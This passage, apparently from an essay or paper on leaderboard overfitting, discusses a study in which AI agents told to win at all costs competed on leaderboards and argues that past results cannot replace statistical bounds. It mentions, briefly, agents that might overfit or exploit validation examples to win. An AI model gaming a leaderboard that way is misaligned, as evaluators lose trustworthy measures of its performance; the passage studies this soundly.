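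The study by Bertran and colleagues is more reassuring, but it did not test the situation of a company whose agents compete on a public leaderboard, where the agents are told to win at all costs and can see only scores. In the study, the agents that could see only scores had neutral instructions, and those told to win at all costs could read the validation examples.

Past results are a far better guide than the bounds to how much a team like those on Kaggle is likely to overfit. But they give no failure probability for an analyst unlike any that researchers have observed, so an evaluator who needs that probability has to get it from a bound.
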